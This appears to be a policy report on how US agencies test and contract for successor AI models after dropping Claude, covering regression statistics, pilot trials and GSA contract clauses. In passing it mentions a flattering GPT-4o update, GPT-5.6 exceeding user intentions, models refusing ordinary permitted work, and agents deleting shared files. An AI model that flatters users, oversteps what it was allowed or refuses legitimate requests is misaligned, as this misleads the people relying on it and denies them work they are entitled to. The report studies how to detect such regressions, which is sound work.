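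A vendor's public account may not show what happened in a particular agency. GOV.UK Chat was using Claude Sonnet 4 by October 2025, soon after the serving faults. Anthropic's incident log lists only its own services as affected, but GOV.UK Chat runs on Amazon's cloud. An official could not tell from the log whether the copies of Claude hosted by Amazon had worked normally. The chatbot's own records would be better evidence.

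Michael's report that Maven's users were happy with the new models can't replace a measured comparison, since the people who tried the GPT-4o update before its launch seemed happy with it too. Running the same intelligence tasks on Claude and the models that replaced it would give much stronger evidence.

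## How agencies compare models and what their tests can detect

The Pentagon compared some possible successors to Claude in the spring of 2026 by having experienced users try them. Civilian agencies can try models side by side on a shared government platform, and anyone can read what vendors publish about their own models. These methods help an agency choose a good model, but they are much less useful for finding questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. An agency can find those errors with a fairly simple test if it has some time and questions from its own work.

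### The Pentagon's 25 power users

The Pentagon's trial began in early March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, a Bloomberg story from May, describes the trial, citing an unnamed senior defence official. The department chose 25 "power users", people who already relied heavily on its AI tools, from five military commands around the world. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven so the department could learn which best supported military operations.

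The users judged the models, but the official did not describe their tasks or say what the department recorded. The official declined to share any metrics or interim rankings, though the Pentagon may publish the final evaluation. The two findings disclosed were that the models responded differently to the same prompts and that varying the prompt from model to model helped get the best results from each.

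The second finding is consistent with the *PromptBridge* results, and it makes models harder to compare fairly. A trial that gives every model the same prompt favours the model the prompt was written for. When each model has its own prompt, the results partly reflect how much effort went into each one. An agency can run both kinds of trial and report both results, as ARC Prize does with its two setups.

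The Star adds that some users had expected to prefer Anthropic but resisted the alternatives less than the Pentagon had feared. That is encouraging for anyone managing the change, but it gives little evidence of whether the answers were right.

### What a preference can show

Suppose, as an invented example, that 15 of the 25 users (60%) preferred one model to another. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the true share among all such users runs from about 41% to 77%, so the model could easily be the less popular of the two. With 100 users, a 60% share would be just enough to rule out an even split.

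Asking each user for more judgments helps less than one might expect, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this as follows:

effective number = total judgments ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of judgments per user and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same user. If 25 users each compare 40 pairs of answers and ρ is 0.2, their 1,000 judgments provide only as much information as about 114 independent ones.

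A larger trial would still measure preference rather than correctness. Users can easily tell whether a model is slow, ignores instructions or writes badly, but they are poor judges of whether it is right about something they didn't know. For example, the analyst who wanted to know which brigade crossed the River Velna might well prefer the model that named one, even if the answer was wrong.

An agency can make a preference trial more informative by hiding the models' names, which matters if some users expect to like Claude best. It can also have users look up the correct answer before they rate any responses, but this requires most of the work of a proper accuracy test.

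### Side-by-side comparison on USAi

Civilian agencies have had a shared place to try models since August 2025, when GSA launched USAi. GSA called it an "evaluation suite" at launch, when it offered a chatbot, code generation, document summaries and dashboards for managers.

FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) reports that GSA puts each model through three evaluations before agencies can try it. One covers safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech, and another covers how well it answers questions. The third is red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to see how well it resists.

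Employees then use the approved models for their everyday work and can compare two of them directly. By September 2025 they could choose from models by OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. USAi automatically collects data (telemetry) on how people use the models and how the models behave. It also shows users which models score highest and lowest for bias.

Each agency gets its own copy of USAi, and GSA cannot see another agency's telemetry. This protects sensitive work, but if one agency discovers that a new model leaves out appeal deadlines, GSA and the other agencies will not find out unless somebody tells them. A recommendation from GAO, Congress's audit office, would help by having GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases for other agencies to use. All four agreed with it.

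Little of the data USAi records is public. GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* explains that the team behind the chatbot studied usage data, surveys and interviews, but the results it gives are quotations from satisfied agencies, one of which said that USAi "makes my work leaner and quicker". These comments are reasonable evidence that people found the platform useful, but they don't help anyone choose between Claude and Gemini.

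In FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025), Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said that an agency using a shared service does not have full control over it or complete freedom to choose its models. GSA's shared platform, USAi, serves general purposes, and GSA might not prioritise a specialised need. An office that mostly reads immigration files would therefore have to test models on immigration files itself.

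In September, GSA began charging federal agencies a platform fee plus the cost of usage for USAi, according to Will (2026) in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, argued in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) that the service is worth paying for. He said GSA handles the "boring" work of acquisition and testing, so agencies can start using AI quickly and avoid lengthy trials that new models may soon make pointless.

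Palmer has a point, since hundreds of agencies do not each need to check whether a model produces hate speech. But GSA's tests are general, and GSA cannot know what a particular office's old model did well. Palmer is also standardising telemetry, which should at least make agencies' measurements easier to compare.

### The agreement between GSA and NIST

In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI measures the capabilities and security of leading models. GSA said CAISI would help it evaluate models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. The two would also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

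NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) reports that the partners planned guidelines for testing models before deployment and tools for agencies to measure performance afterwards. With such tools, an agency could notice when a vendor changed a model already in service.

The announcements described future work and contained no test results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent leader, and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also stopped publishing its research. The centre may still be helping GSA privately, but outsiders cannot check its methods or reuse its results.

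Published guidance covers only part of what an agency needs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft guide in early 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The guide that NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued in July omits tests of refusals and of AI agents, though it refers readers to other documents for the agent tests. Yet refusals and how agents behave can change a great deal when an agency changes models.

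NIST also runs a voluntary testing programme in which developers run their models on blind data (Defense One, 2026). This data is not meant for training, so a good score is less likely to come from memorised answers. The programme has started with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet help agencies compare chatbots. But any agency can reduce the risk of memorised answers by keeping its own test questions private.

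### What vendors publish about their own models

Vendors usually release a model card or system card with a major new model. They choose the tests, run them and decide which results to publish, although outside testers sometimes take part.

Vendors can be candid in these cards, as OpenAI was about GPT-5.6 exceeding what users intended. The cards are most useful for comparing a model with its predecessor from the same vendor. Two vendors may test different things, or test the same thing with different prompts and reasoning settings, so an agency moving from Claude to ChatGPT cannot directly compare their cards. No vendor has tested its model with the agency's own system prompt and documents, so it makes sense to use a card as a list of things to check.

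### Counting the answers that changed

An agency can check for regressions by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers to each one. Past requests make the best questions, as long as a specialist has confirmed the right response to each. The set should include questions with false premises and requests the models should decline. The agency should also ask both models for a confidence level with each answer to check their calibration.

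Here is an invented result for 1,000 items:

| | Successor right | Successor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 770 | 80 | 850 |
| Old model wrong | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 85% to 87%. A manager who saw only those two figures would probably approve the replacement. The table also shows that the successor fixed 100 of the old model's errors but got 80 items wrong that the old model had got right. These 80 items are its negative flips.

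Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, defined the compatibility score that summarises such losses:

compatibility score = items both models get right ÷ items the old model gets right

In the example it is 770 ÷ 850, or about 91%. A successor that introduced no new errors would score 100%.

Researchers also report a negative flip rate, but they divide the number of negative flips by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of image recognition, divides by all the items, which gives 8% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the items the old model got right, which gives 9.4%. An agency comparing two reports should check which total each one uses.

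A new version of a model can perform much better overall and still have low compatibility with the old one. Bansal and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict which hospital patients would die, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. One type of model improved from 0.68 to 0.77 on a standard measure of predictive performance. Its compatibility score was 40%, which means the later version was wrong on 60% of the cases that the earlier one had got right.

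*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found negative flips in language software too, across several tasks that involved sorting text into categories. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) tested more recent language models and found negative flip rates of more than 60% in some updates. Summarisation tests produced especially many flips because small changes in wording affect the scores, so these flips may not matter to a reader.

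They also found more negative flips in updates with smaller overall gains. If the same holds for today's models, an agency that replaces one leading model with another of similar quality should expect many answers to change.

Some flips are on easy questions. Sheng and Lu asked two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model to pick the loudest animal on Earth. The older version correctly chose the blue whale, but the newer one chose the howler monkey.

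### Whether the gain is real

The successor in the example got 20 more items right, which could be luck. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, looks only at the items on which the two models differed:

test value = (gained − lost)² ÷ (gained + lost)

On the other 820 items, both models were right or both were wrong, so those items don't help determine which model is better. If the models were equally accurate, each of the 180 changed items would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. With 100 gains and 80 losses, the test statistic is 20² ÷ 180, or 2.22, below the 3.84 required by the usual 5% standard. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time (p ≈ 0.14), so the gain is unproven. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of 0.6 percentage points to a gain of 4.6. The new model also got 80 items wrong that the old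 one got right.

Very different results can produce the same accuracy figures. If the successor had gained 25 items and lost five, accuracy would still have risen from 85% to 87%, but the test value would be 13.3, the p-value about 0.0003 and the compatibility score 99.4%. An agency that hires a contractor to compare models should therefore ask for all four numbers in the table.

Confirming a small gain takes many questions. If the successor really were two points better and 18% of answers changed, an agency would need about 3,500 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming the gain. In February 2026, NIST published a more elaborate statistical method in report AI 800-3. The method estimates how difficult each question is and often estimates the uncertainty more precisely. NIST demonstrated it on 22 leading models and three public benchmarks.

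Many offices can skip this question. If the vendor is about to retire the old model, they don't need proof that the successor is better on average, and reading the 80 lost items is more useful. If those items are scattered, there may be nothing to fix. If 30 of them concern appeal deadlines, an engineer can add an instruction to the prompt and test again.

Errors also matter more on cases where users trust the model, such as the unchecked names on the visa forms. Bansal and colleagues distinguish these from errors on cases where users don't trust it.

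### Asking more than once

A model may answer the same question differently on different days, so some apparent flips are due to chance. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each of 1,000 items right, an agency that compared two runs of it would find about 90 negative flips and a compatibility score of about 90%, although nothing had changed. The successor in the example did hardly any better than that. An agency therefore needs to compare two runs of the old model before it attributes flips to the new one.

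Sheng and Lu avoided the problem by using a setting that always picks the most likely next token, but not every hosted model offers this. They also cite Jon-Paul Cacioli, who argues that sampling several answers to each question is more reliable than counting flips from one run. For example, if correct answers to a question fall from nine in ten to three in ten, performance on that question has clearly got worse.

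Ten runs of 1,000 items on two models would take 20,000 requests. Running everything once and then repeating only the 180 changed items ten times on each model would take 5,600. The agency has to repeat them on both models because the old model may have got some of them right by luck. This plan misses items that both models got right in the first run if the successor did so only by luck.

### Failures too rare to show up

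Some failures, such as an agent deleting a shared file, are serious enough to matter to an agency even if they are rare. If the successor model completes 300 trials without deleting a shared file, the agency still cannot conclude that it never will.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials with no failures. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

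Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the task. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. At that pace, a 1% failure rate would mean about ten bad targets a day for human reviewers to catch.

The trials also have to resemble the real work and be independent of each other. Running 20 scenarios 15 times each produces 300 results, but the agency has still tried only 20 situations. If the model behaves dangerously when a disk is full, but no scenario includes a full disk, more repetitions will not reveal the problem.

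Testers can find rare failures faster by creating conditions that make them more likely, for example by giving the agent more permissions than it needs and a file that obstructs its task. They will then know that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

### Running both models at once

Even a good test set leaves out requests that nobody thought of. Engineers can cover some of these with parallel running, in which both models receive the same live requests for a while. Staff see only the old model's answers, so the new model's mistakes harm no one.

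If an office received 2,000 requests a week and ran both models on each one, it would have 4,000 pairs of answers after two weeks. If software marked 15% of the pairs as different in substance, staff would need about 20 hours to read those 600 pairs at two minutes each. They should also read a sample of the matching pairs, because both models may give the same wrong answer.

When an agency runs two models in parallel, it pays for both and sends its data to two vendors, each of which needs security approval. If the models are agents working on the same request, they could send the same letter twice. Engineers can prevent this by recording the successor's tool calls without carrying them out, but the successor then doesn't receive the results, so this works poorly for long tasks.

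Agencies can also have little time for testing. Azure Government allows about 30 days to test a replacement, so an office that spent two weeks writing test questions would have about two weeks left to run both models.

### Staged release and a way back

Parallel running shows how the successor answers, but not how people react to it. To find that out, an agency can release the successor in stages, perhaps to 5% of staff, then 25%, then everyone.

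The first stage limits the harm but also makes errors slower to detect. Suppose the successor makes a serious error in 1% of requests. In the office with 2,000 requests a week, a full release would cause about 20 serious errors in the first week, and a 5% release about one. But the 5% release would have only a 63% chance of producing any serious errors that week. The office would need three weeks to collect 300 requests, and even if none of them produced a serious error, the rule of three would not rule out an error rate of 1%.

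A few choices make the results easier to interpret. The agency should assign people to the new model at random, because volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts. Each person should stay on one model, so that they can get used to how it responds. Managers should decide in advance which results would stop the release, because they may be tempted to explain away a problem once a launch is under way.

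An agency can stop using the new model only if the old one is still running, with its own prompts and settings. Engineers should already have practised switching back. The application should also record which model wrote each answer. Otherwise, an agency that switches back after three weeks cannot tell which of its letters need correcting.

The civilian agencies that had to stop using Claude at once could not switch back to it. Agencies also cannot switch back to a model that its vendor has retired. An agency therefore needs a fallback that does not depend on the old vendor for any system that must not fail.

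Sheng and Lu tested an approach in which software sends only the riskiest requests back to the old model. They looked for warning signs of a negative flip, such as low confidence in the new model's answer. On multiple-choice questions that the old model had got right, confidence ranked a flip as riskier than an answer that stayed right 82–85% of the time on their main test. In real use, though, nobody knows which questions the old model got right, and over all the questions the figure fell to 59–63%, when chance would give 50%. No other signal worked well for every task and every update.

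Sheng and Lu then sent 10% of requests back to the old model in three trial cases. This repaired some flips but also discarded some of the new model's better answers. Only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three problems in a set of 164 programming problems. They present this as a proof of concept. They tested small open-weight models and updates within one model family. Their signals also need access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial vendors do not provide, so an agency moving from Claude to GPT could not use the method as it stands.

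### The cost of testing and the cost of delay

Military policy favours speed. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, and that a presidential memorandum in June also set a one-month deadline for deploying new models. The memorandum called for reliable and controllable AI as well, but it did not make any office responsible for ensuring this or direct any money to the work.

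Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption and think the Pentagon was right to remove many old barriers, but they argue that rushed testing defeats its own purpose. They say that if nobody has identified how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and stop using it. That is plausible, though operators seem at least as likely to trust a fluent chatbot too much.

Delaying a switch to a better model also leads to errors. If the successor in the example really is better, it makes 20 fewer errors per 1,000 requests. An office with 2,000 requests a week would then make about 40 extra errors for each week it delayed the switch, or about 160 over four weeks of testing.

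This sum treats all errors as equally harmful. The successor removes 100 old errors and adds 80 new ones, so it does more harm than good if a new error is more than 1.25 times as harmful as an old one. New errors probably do more harm at first, because staff have learned to catch the old ones. An office in that position may lose nothing by testing for a few weeks, particularly if it uses the time to fix the prompt and warn the staff.

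The work is modest for a text application. Marking 1,000 answers from each of two models at two minutes an answer takes about 67 hours, or just under two weeks for one person. An agency that already has a test set and the old model's marked answers needs half that time, so it could meet a 30-day deadline and still have time for parallel running. An agency that starts writing questions on the day a new model comes out probably could not. The funding Kane and Chaudhry found lacking would therefore be best spent on preparing test sets and marked answers in advance.

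Waiting for test results can be more dangerous than switching if the old model has a security flaw or its vendor is about to shut it down. The agency can then switch first, limit what the new model may do, and lift the limits as results come in.

### Keeping several models ready

In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies approved to supply AI on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. An agency with several working models can keep operating if a vendor has an outage, withdraws a product or falls out with the government. It can also match models to tasks. The official who described the 25-user trial thought that certain models might work better in certain scenarios.

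Using several vendors requires more testing. If three vendors each release a new version every two months, an agency has 18 new models to test a year. At 33 hours to mark each model's answers, a single application would take about 600 hours, or roughly a third of one employee's working year. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation staff or facilities to match its longer list of vendors.

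Each model also needs its own prompts, and staff who switch between three models must learn what mistakes each one tends to make. They may be tempted to ask all three and keep the answer they like best. Agreement between two models is some reassurance, but models trained on much of the same text can make the same error. Two models hosted on the same cloud can also become unavailable in the same outage.

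Most offices could manage with one main model and one reserve. If nobody uses the reserve, its prompts become outdated because engineers keep improving the main model's prompts and forget the reserve's. An agency can prevent this by giving the reserve perhaps 5% of ordinary work every week. Some of the staff then know how it behaves, and a broken prompt causes a minor complaint in a normal week instead of a failure in an emergency.

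## Contract terms and rules on testing a replacement

An agency with a good test set and a reserve model can still learn of a replacement too late to use either. Its contract and the rules for its kind of work determine whether it gets a warning and whether anyone has to test the successor. US rules mostly entitle agencies to documents, notice and access. They require testing for only a few kinds of system, and none of them limits how often a model may accept a false premise, refuse a legitimate request or sound sure when it is wrong.

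### The duty to test civilian systems

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in civilian agencies. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it.

M-25-21 makes the agency responsible for testing, whoever built the model. Its strictest requirements cover high-impact AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment, and it has to monitor the system afterwards. If the agency cannot inspect the model, it can test it by sending it questions and judging the answers. An application that helps decide who gets disability benefits would normally count as high-impact. A chatbot that drafts letters and summarises cables normally would not, so the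 State Department could probably replace Claude in StateChat without meeting these requirements.

Replacing a model does not appear to trigger a new impact assessment automatically. The requirement applies to the use, such as deciding benefit claims, and the use stays the same when the model changes. OMB's previous memorandum, from 2024, called for a human review after any significant modification to the AI. M-25-21 relies on periodic updates and on monitoring that should detect changes after deployment. But the assessment also has to cover how well the model suits the task, and a description of Claude's abilities is out of date once the application runs on GPT-4.1. A careful agency would redo that part before the switch, though an agency that waited for its next scheduled review could argue that it had followed M-25-21.

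Whether a new model needs fresh security approval is also a matter of judgement. Under NIST's guidelines, an official may have to reauthorise a system after a significant change, meaning one likely to affect its security or privacy. The official decides whether a new model counts as a significant change. A model from outside the approved cloud service probably would, but an upgrade within the service, such as GPT-5.6, may not.

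### Model cards and optional test results

OMB's director, Vought, added disclosure rules in December 2025 through memorandum M-26-04. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply President Trump's order against "woke AI". The order requires models to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

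An agency that buys a language model must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, user guides, and a way to report outputs that break the two principles. These documents help only a little in choosing a replacement. For example, an acceptable use policy lists what the vendor forbids, but it does not show how often the model refuses permitted work.

The more useful information is optional. An agency may ask which outputs the vendor's filters restrict and what instructions the system prompt contains for responding when information is incomplete. It may also ask for benchmark scores that compare a model's honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. Vought suggests that agencies may want more documents for chatbots the public will use.

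A good score on ambiguous questions would not show how a model handles questions with false premises. If an applicant has two visas, "When does her visa expire?" is ambiguous, and a model might ask which visa the employee means. If she has none, the question rests on a false premise, and the same model might invent a date.

Agencies make these requests when they issue a solicitation or an order. If a vendor upgrades the model halfway through a contract, there may be no new order and so no new request. Vought says only that agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components. An agency could therefore have a model card on file for a model it no longer uses.

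M-26-04 does not apply to national security systems, a legal category of military and intelligence systems exempt from many civilian AI rules, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where feasible. The exemption depends on the system rather than the department, so the memorandum may still cover ordinary office software at the Pentagon. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

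### GSA's first draft

GSA tried to put stronger rights into the contracts. It published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, soon after the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

The draft required a contractor retiring or replacing a model to use "reasonable effort" to give the agency access to the successor while the old model was still running. The overlap had to last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The overlap requirement is the most useful term for finding negative flips, because the agency can send both models the same questions and compare the answers.

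Marking 1,000 answers from each model would take one person most of the fifteen days, leaving little time to write the questions or fix a prompt. The draft also did not define "major" or "minor", and vendors number their own versions. Gemini 3.6 Flash sounds like a minor update to Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the newer model described invented events, works and places as real much more often.

The contractor also had seven days to tell the government about any change it identified that materially increased bias, weakened safety guardrails or made answers less truthful. The notice had to explain the change, how the contractor had evaluated it, and any drawbacks found. The government could run its own automated benchmarks at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and the contractor had to provide the tools to do so.

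A benchmark of the deployed system tests the model together with the agency's own system prompt, filters and search index.

### From the June revision to the clause in force

GSA published a revised clause on 17 June, narrowing it to language models that process government data. Within that scope, the law firm PilieroMazza found the duties "far more detailed and enforceable". GSA kept the 30- and 15-day periods. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that GSA added a definition of "material change" and clarified what contractors had to report and when. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that contractors also had to report any known failure to comply with the clause.

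GSA first tightened and then loosened the clause's requirement on truthfulness. The March draft required contractors to use "commercial efforts" to make a system follow the unbiased AI principles. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June version dropped that qualifier, so contractors had to ensure compliance. No vendor can promise that a language model will always be truthful, and the final version requires "reasonable efforts".

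The final clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a deviation from its regulations, which makes it binding policy while formal rulemaking continues. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but need not. GSA also planned to include it in a November update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large programme of pre-negotiated contracts, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another Wiley alert. The clause applies to GSA's contracts, so it probably does not cover software that the Pentagon buys directly.

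*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, describes the final terms on model changes. The table combines Zava's account with Will's. Small differences in wording matter in a contract, so an agency should work from GSA's official text rather than a summary.

| Term | March draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the successor alongside the old model | Reasonable effort, for 30 days (major version) or 15 (minor) | Reasonable efforts, for the same periods |
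| Notice of harmful changes | Within 7 days of identifying them | Within 7 days of identifying them |
| Government benchmarks on the live system | Contractor must provide tools | Contractor must make best efforts to provide tools |
| Truthful answers | Commercial efforts | Reasonable efforts |
| Suspending the model | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Forbidden | No ban reported |

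The terms therefore still include most of what an agency needs to compare two models, but they impose weaker duties. Zava warns that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access. A contractor that asked the vendor for early access and got none might well have met its obligation.

The notice term has a larger gap, because the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, and a contractor in that position would have had nothing to report until users complained. Under this clause, a vendor that tests thoroughly will have more to disclose than one that hardly tests.

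The notice also goes to the government as the customer, which in practice may mean a contracting officer. Neither Will nor Zava describes a duty to pass the notice on to the chatbot's users, even though they are the ones who need to know that it may now make different mistakes.

Zava reports that contractors must also provide summaries of an agent's actions and of which model a router chose, to the extent that the system records them. An agency investigating a regression could use these to find out whether a router had started sending its requests to a different model. At the end of a contract, the contractor must delete the government's data, including embeddings and search indexes, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. An agency that wants to compare the old model's answers with its successor's should therefore export the old answers before the contract ends.

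The clause does little to help an agency when the government itself orders a model's removal. The overlap period applies when a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, but in February 2026 it was the president who ended the use of Claude. The government can now suspend a model at any time, and the clause does not require it to test the replacement first.

### The ban on refusals

Under the March draft, an AI system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the contractor's or vendor's "discretionary policies". This ban was part of a licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose, which was similar to what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic.

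The ban would have affected only some refusals, because GSA said it did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. Refusals learned in training could therefore remain, but the vendor would have had to lift any filter or usage rule that blocked lawful work. The effect would have varied widely by subject. In the cybersecurity tests by Saebo and colleagues, nearly all refusals by commercial models came from filters or automatic switches to another model, so the ban could have removed most of them. But a model trained to refuse questions about explosives might have continued to refuse them.

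The draft required a contractor to remove restrictions that rested on its own policies, but also to report changes that weakened safety guardrails "impacting lawful usage". A contractor that switched off a filter to meet the first requirement might have had to report the change under the second. The two requirements are compatible, since the government may reasonably want both fewer restrictions and notice of their removal, but an agency receiving the notice would still have had to decide what to put in the filter's place.

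Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June revision scaled back the broad licence. Neither Will's article on the final clause nor Zava's post mentions a ban on refusals, which suggests but does not prove that GSA dropped it. According to the Wiley alert, the final clause takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service. Even without a ban, then, a vendor may be unable to rely on a usage policy that conflicts with a right the clause gives the government.

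If the ban is gone, the remaining terms cover unwanted compliance better than over-refusal. The contractor must report weakened guardrails once it identifies the change, which covers a successor that answers harmful requests its predecessor declined. But a successor that refuses twice as many ordinary requests has stronger guardrails, so the agency would have to argue that the extra refusals count as worse performance.

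### Contractors that do not control the model

Many agencies buy AI through a reseller or as part of another company's software. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) set out these companies' objections to the June version of the clause. The coalition argued that most contractors integrate or use somebody else's model, so they cannot guarantee that it is neutral or make its developer reveal the steps the model takes. It asked GSA not to hold a contractor liable when a commercial AI provider refuses to change its terms or share information. Jenner & Block also said that some AI providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

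OMB had already accepted part of this argument. Vought acknowledges that what a reseller can disclose depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate, and tells agencies to take that into account.

GSA made a similar concession in the final clause. Zava reports that when a third party decides to retire a model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice and must then use best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it becomes available. An agency that buys through a reseller may therefore not get its 30 days.

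On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. A reseller that took all five business days to notify its customers would have told them on 7 October, with 54 days left. That is enough time for a proper comparison if the successor is available immediately. If the successor arrived on the reseller's platform in mid-November, the agency would have about two weeks.

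Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also the model that StateChat lost in March. After its retirement, the State Department could no longer query it through Anthropic's own service to see what had changed. OpenAI's Evals, a tool for testing models, was due to close the same day, so some customers may have had to rebuild their tests just when they needed them.

The contractors are right that a reseller cannot stop a vendor from retiring a model or inspect how the vendor trained it. Their argument is weaker for testing a model's behaviour, because a reseller can send the model 500 questions as easily as the agency can. M-25-21 allows that kind of testing when nobody can look inside the model. A contract could therefore reasonably require the reseller to run the agency's questions on the old and new models and hand over every answer, without making it responsible for the results.

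### Vendors that grade themselves

Agencies often judge a vendor on evidence that the vendor supplies. Under M-26-04, they learn about a model mainly from what its vendor chooses to measure, and the optional bias results are also the vendor's own. Contractors can show that they comply with GSA's clause partly through attestations from their subcontractors.

Vendors have reasons to present their models well, but their self-assessments have some value. They know more about their models than anyone else, and OpenAI's own system card disclosed that GPT-5.6 exceeded users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5. The more common problem is probably that a vendor has no reason to test what one particular agency cares about. OpenAI could report every result honestly without having tested whether its model invents appeal deadlines. Zava advises private buyers to keep control of both the test cases and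 the method of judging the answers, because a customer without its own tests can't make use of the evaluation period before it ends.

The government's right to run its own benchmarks addresses this, but the software industry objected to how GSA planned to use it. Under the March draft, the government owned its test questions and did not have to show them to the contractor. BSA, an industry group, asked for "widely available evaluation methods" instead of undisclosed government standards.

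A vendor cannot easily fix a fault, or dispute an unfair grade, if it never sees the test questions. But once the questions are public, models may memorise the answers. An agency can partly address both concerns by publishing its grading rules and a few dozen sample questions while keeping the rest private. It could also show the vendor any failed items that lead to a suspension, then replace those items in the next test.

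People outside the industry worried more about what the government would test for. The final clause allows assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supported testing for bias but did not know what that last phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the clause to pressure vendors, though less easily than under the earlier drafts.

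Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law professor who questioned HHS's reasons for keeping Claude, welcomed the removal of most references to the unbiased AI principles and called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Contractors must still document how they test for those principles if the government asks. A more specific requirement would be easier for contractors to meet and harder for officials to misuse for a political purpose. For example, it could require a model to correct at least 80% of the false premises in a given set of questions while challenging no more than 5% of the true ones.

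Some of the companies involved wanted less regulation. Palantir, which had to replace Claude in Maven, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to parts of the June version.

### Thirty days at the Pentagon

National security systems have their own rules, and the recent ones mostly concern speed. Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 sets the 30-day deadline for adopting leading models and makes such speed a primary criterion for choosing vendors. It calls for contracts to allow any lawful use, and for benchmarks of "model objectivity". It also lets officials waive requirements that slow AI down, unless a statute imposes them. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, where models do not reliably do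 what people intend.

The president's June memorandum on AI in national security set a similar deadline. Kane and Chaudhry noted that it made nobody responsible for making sure the AI is reliable and controllable.

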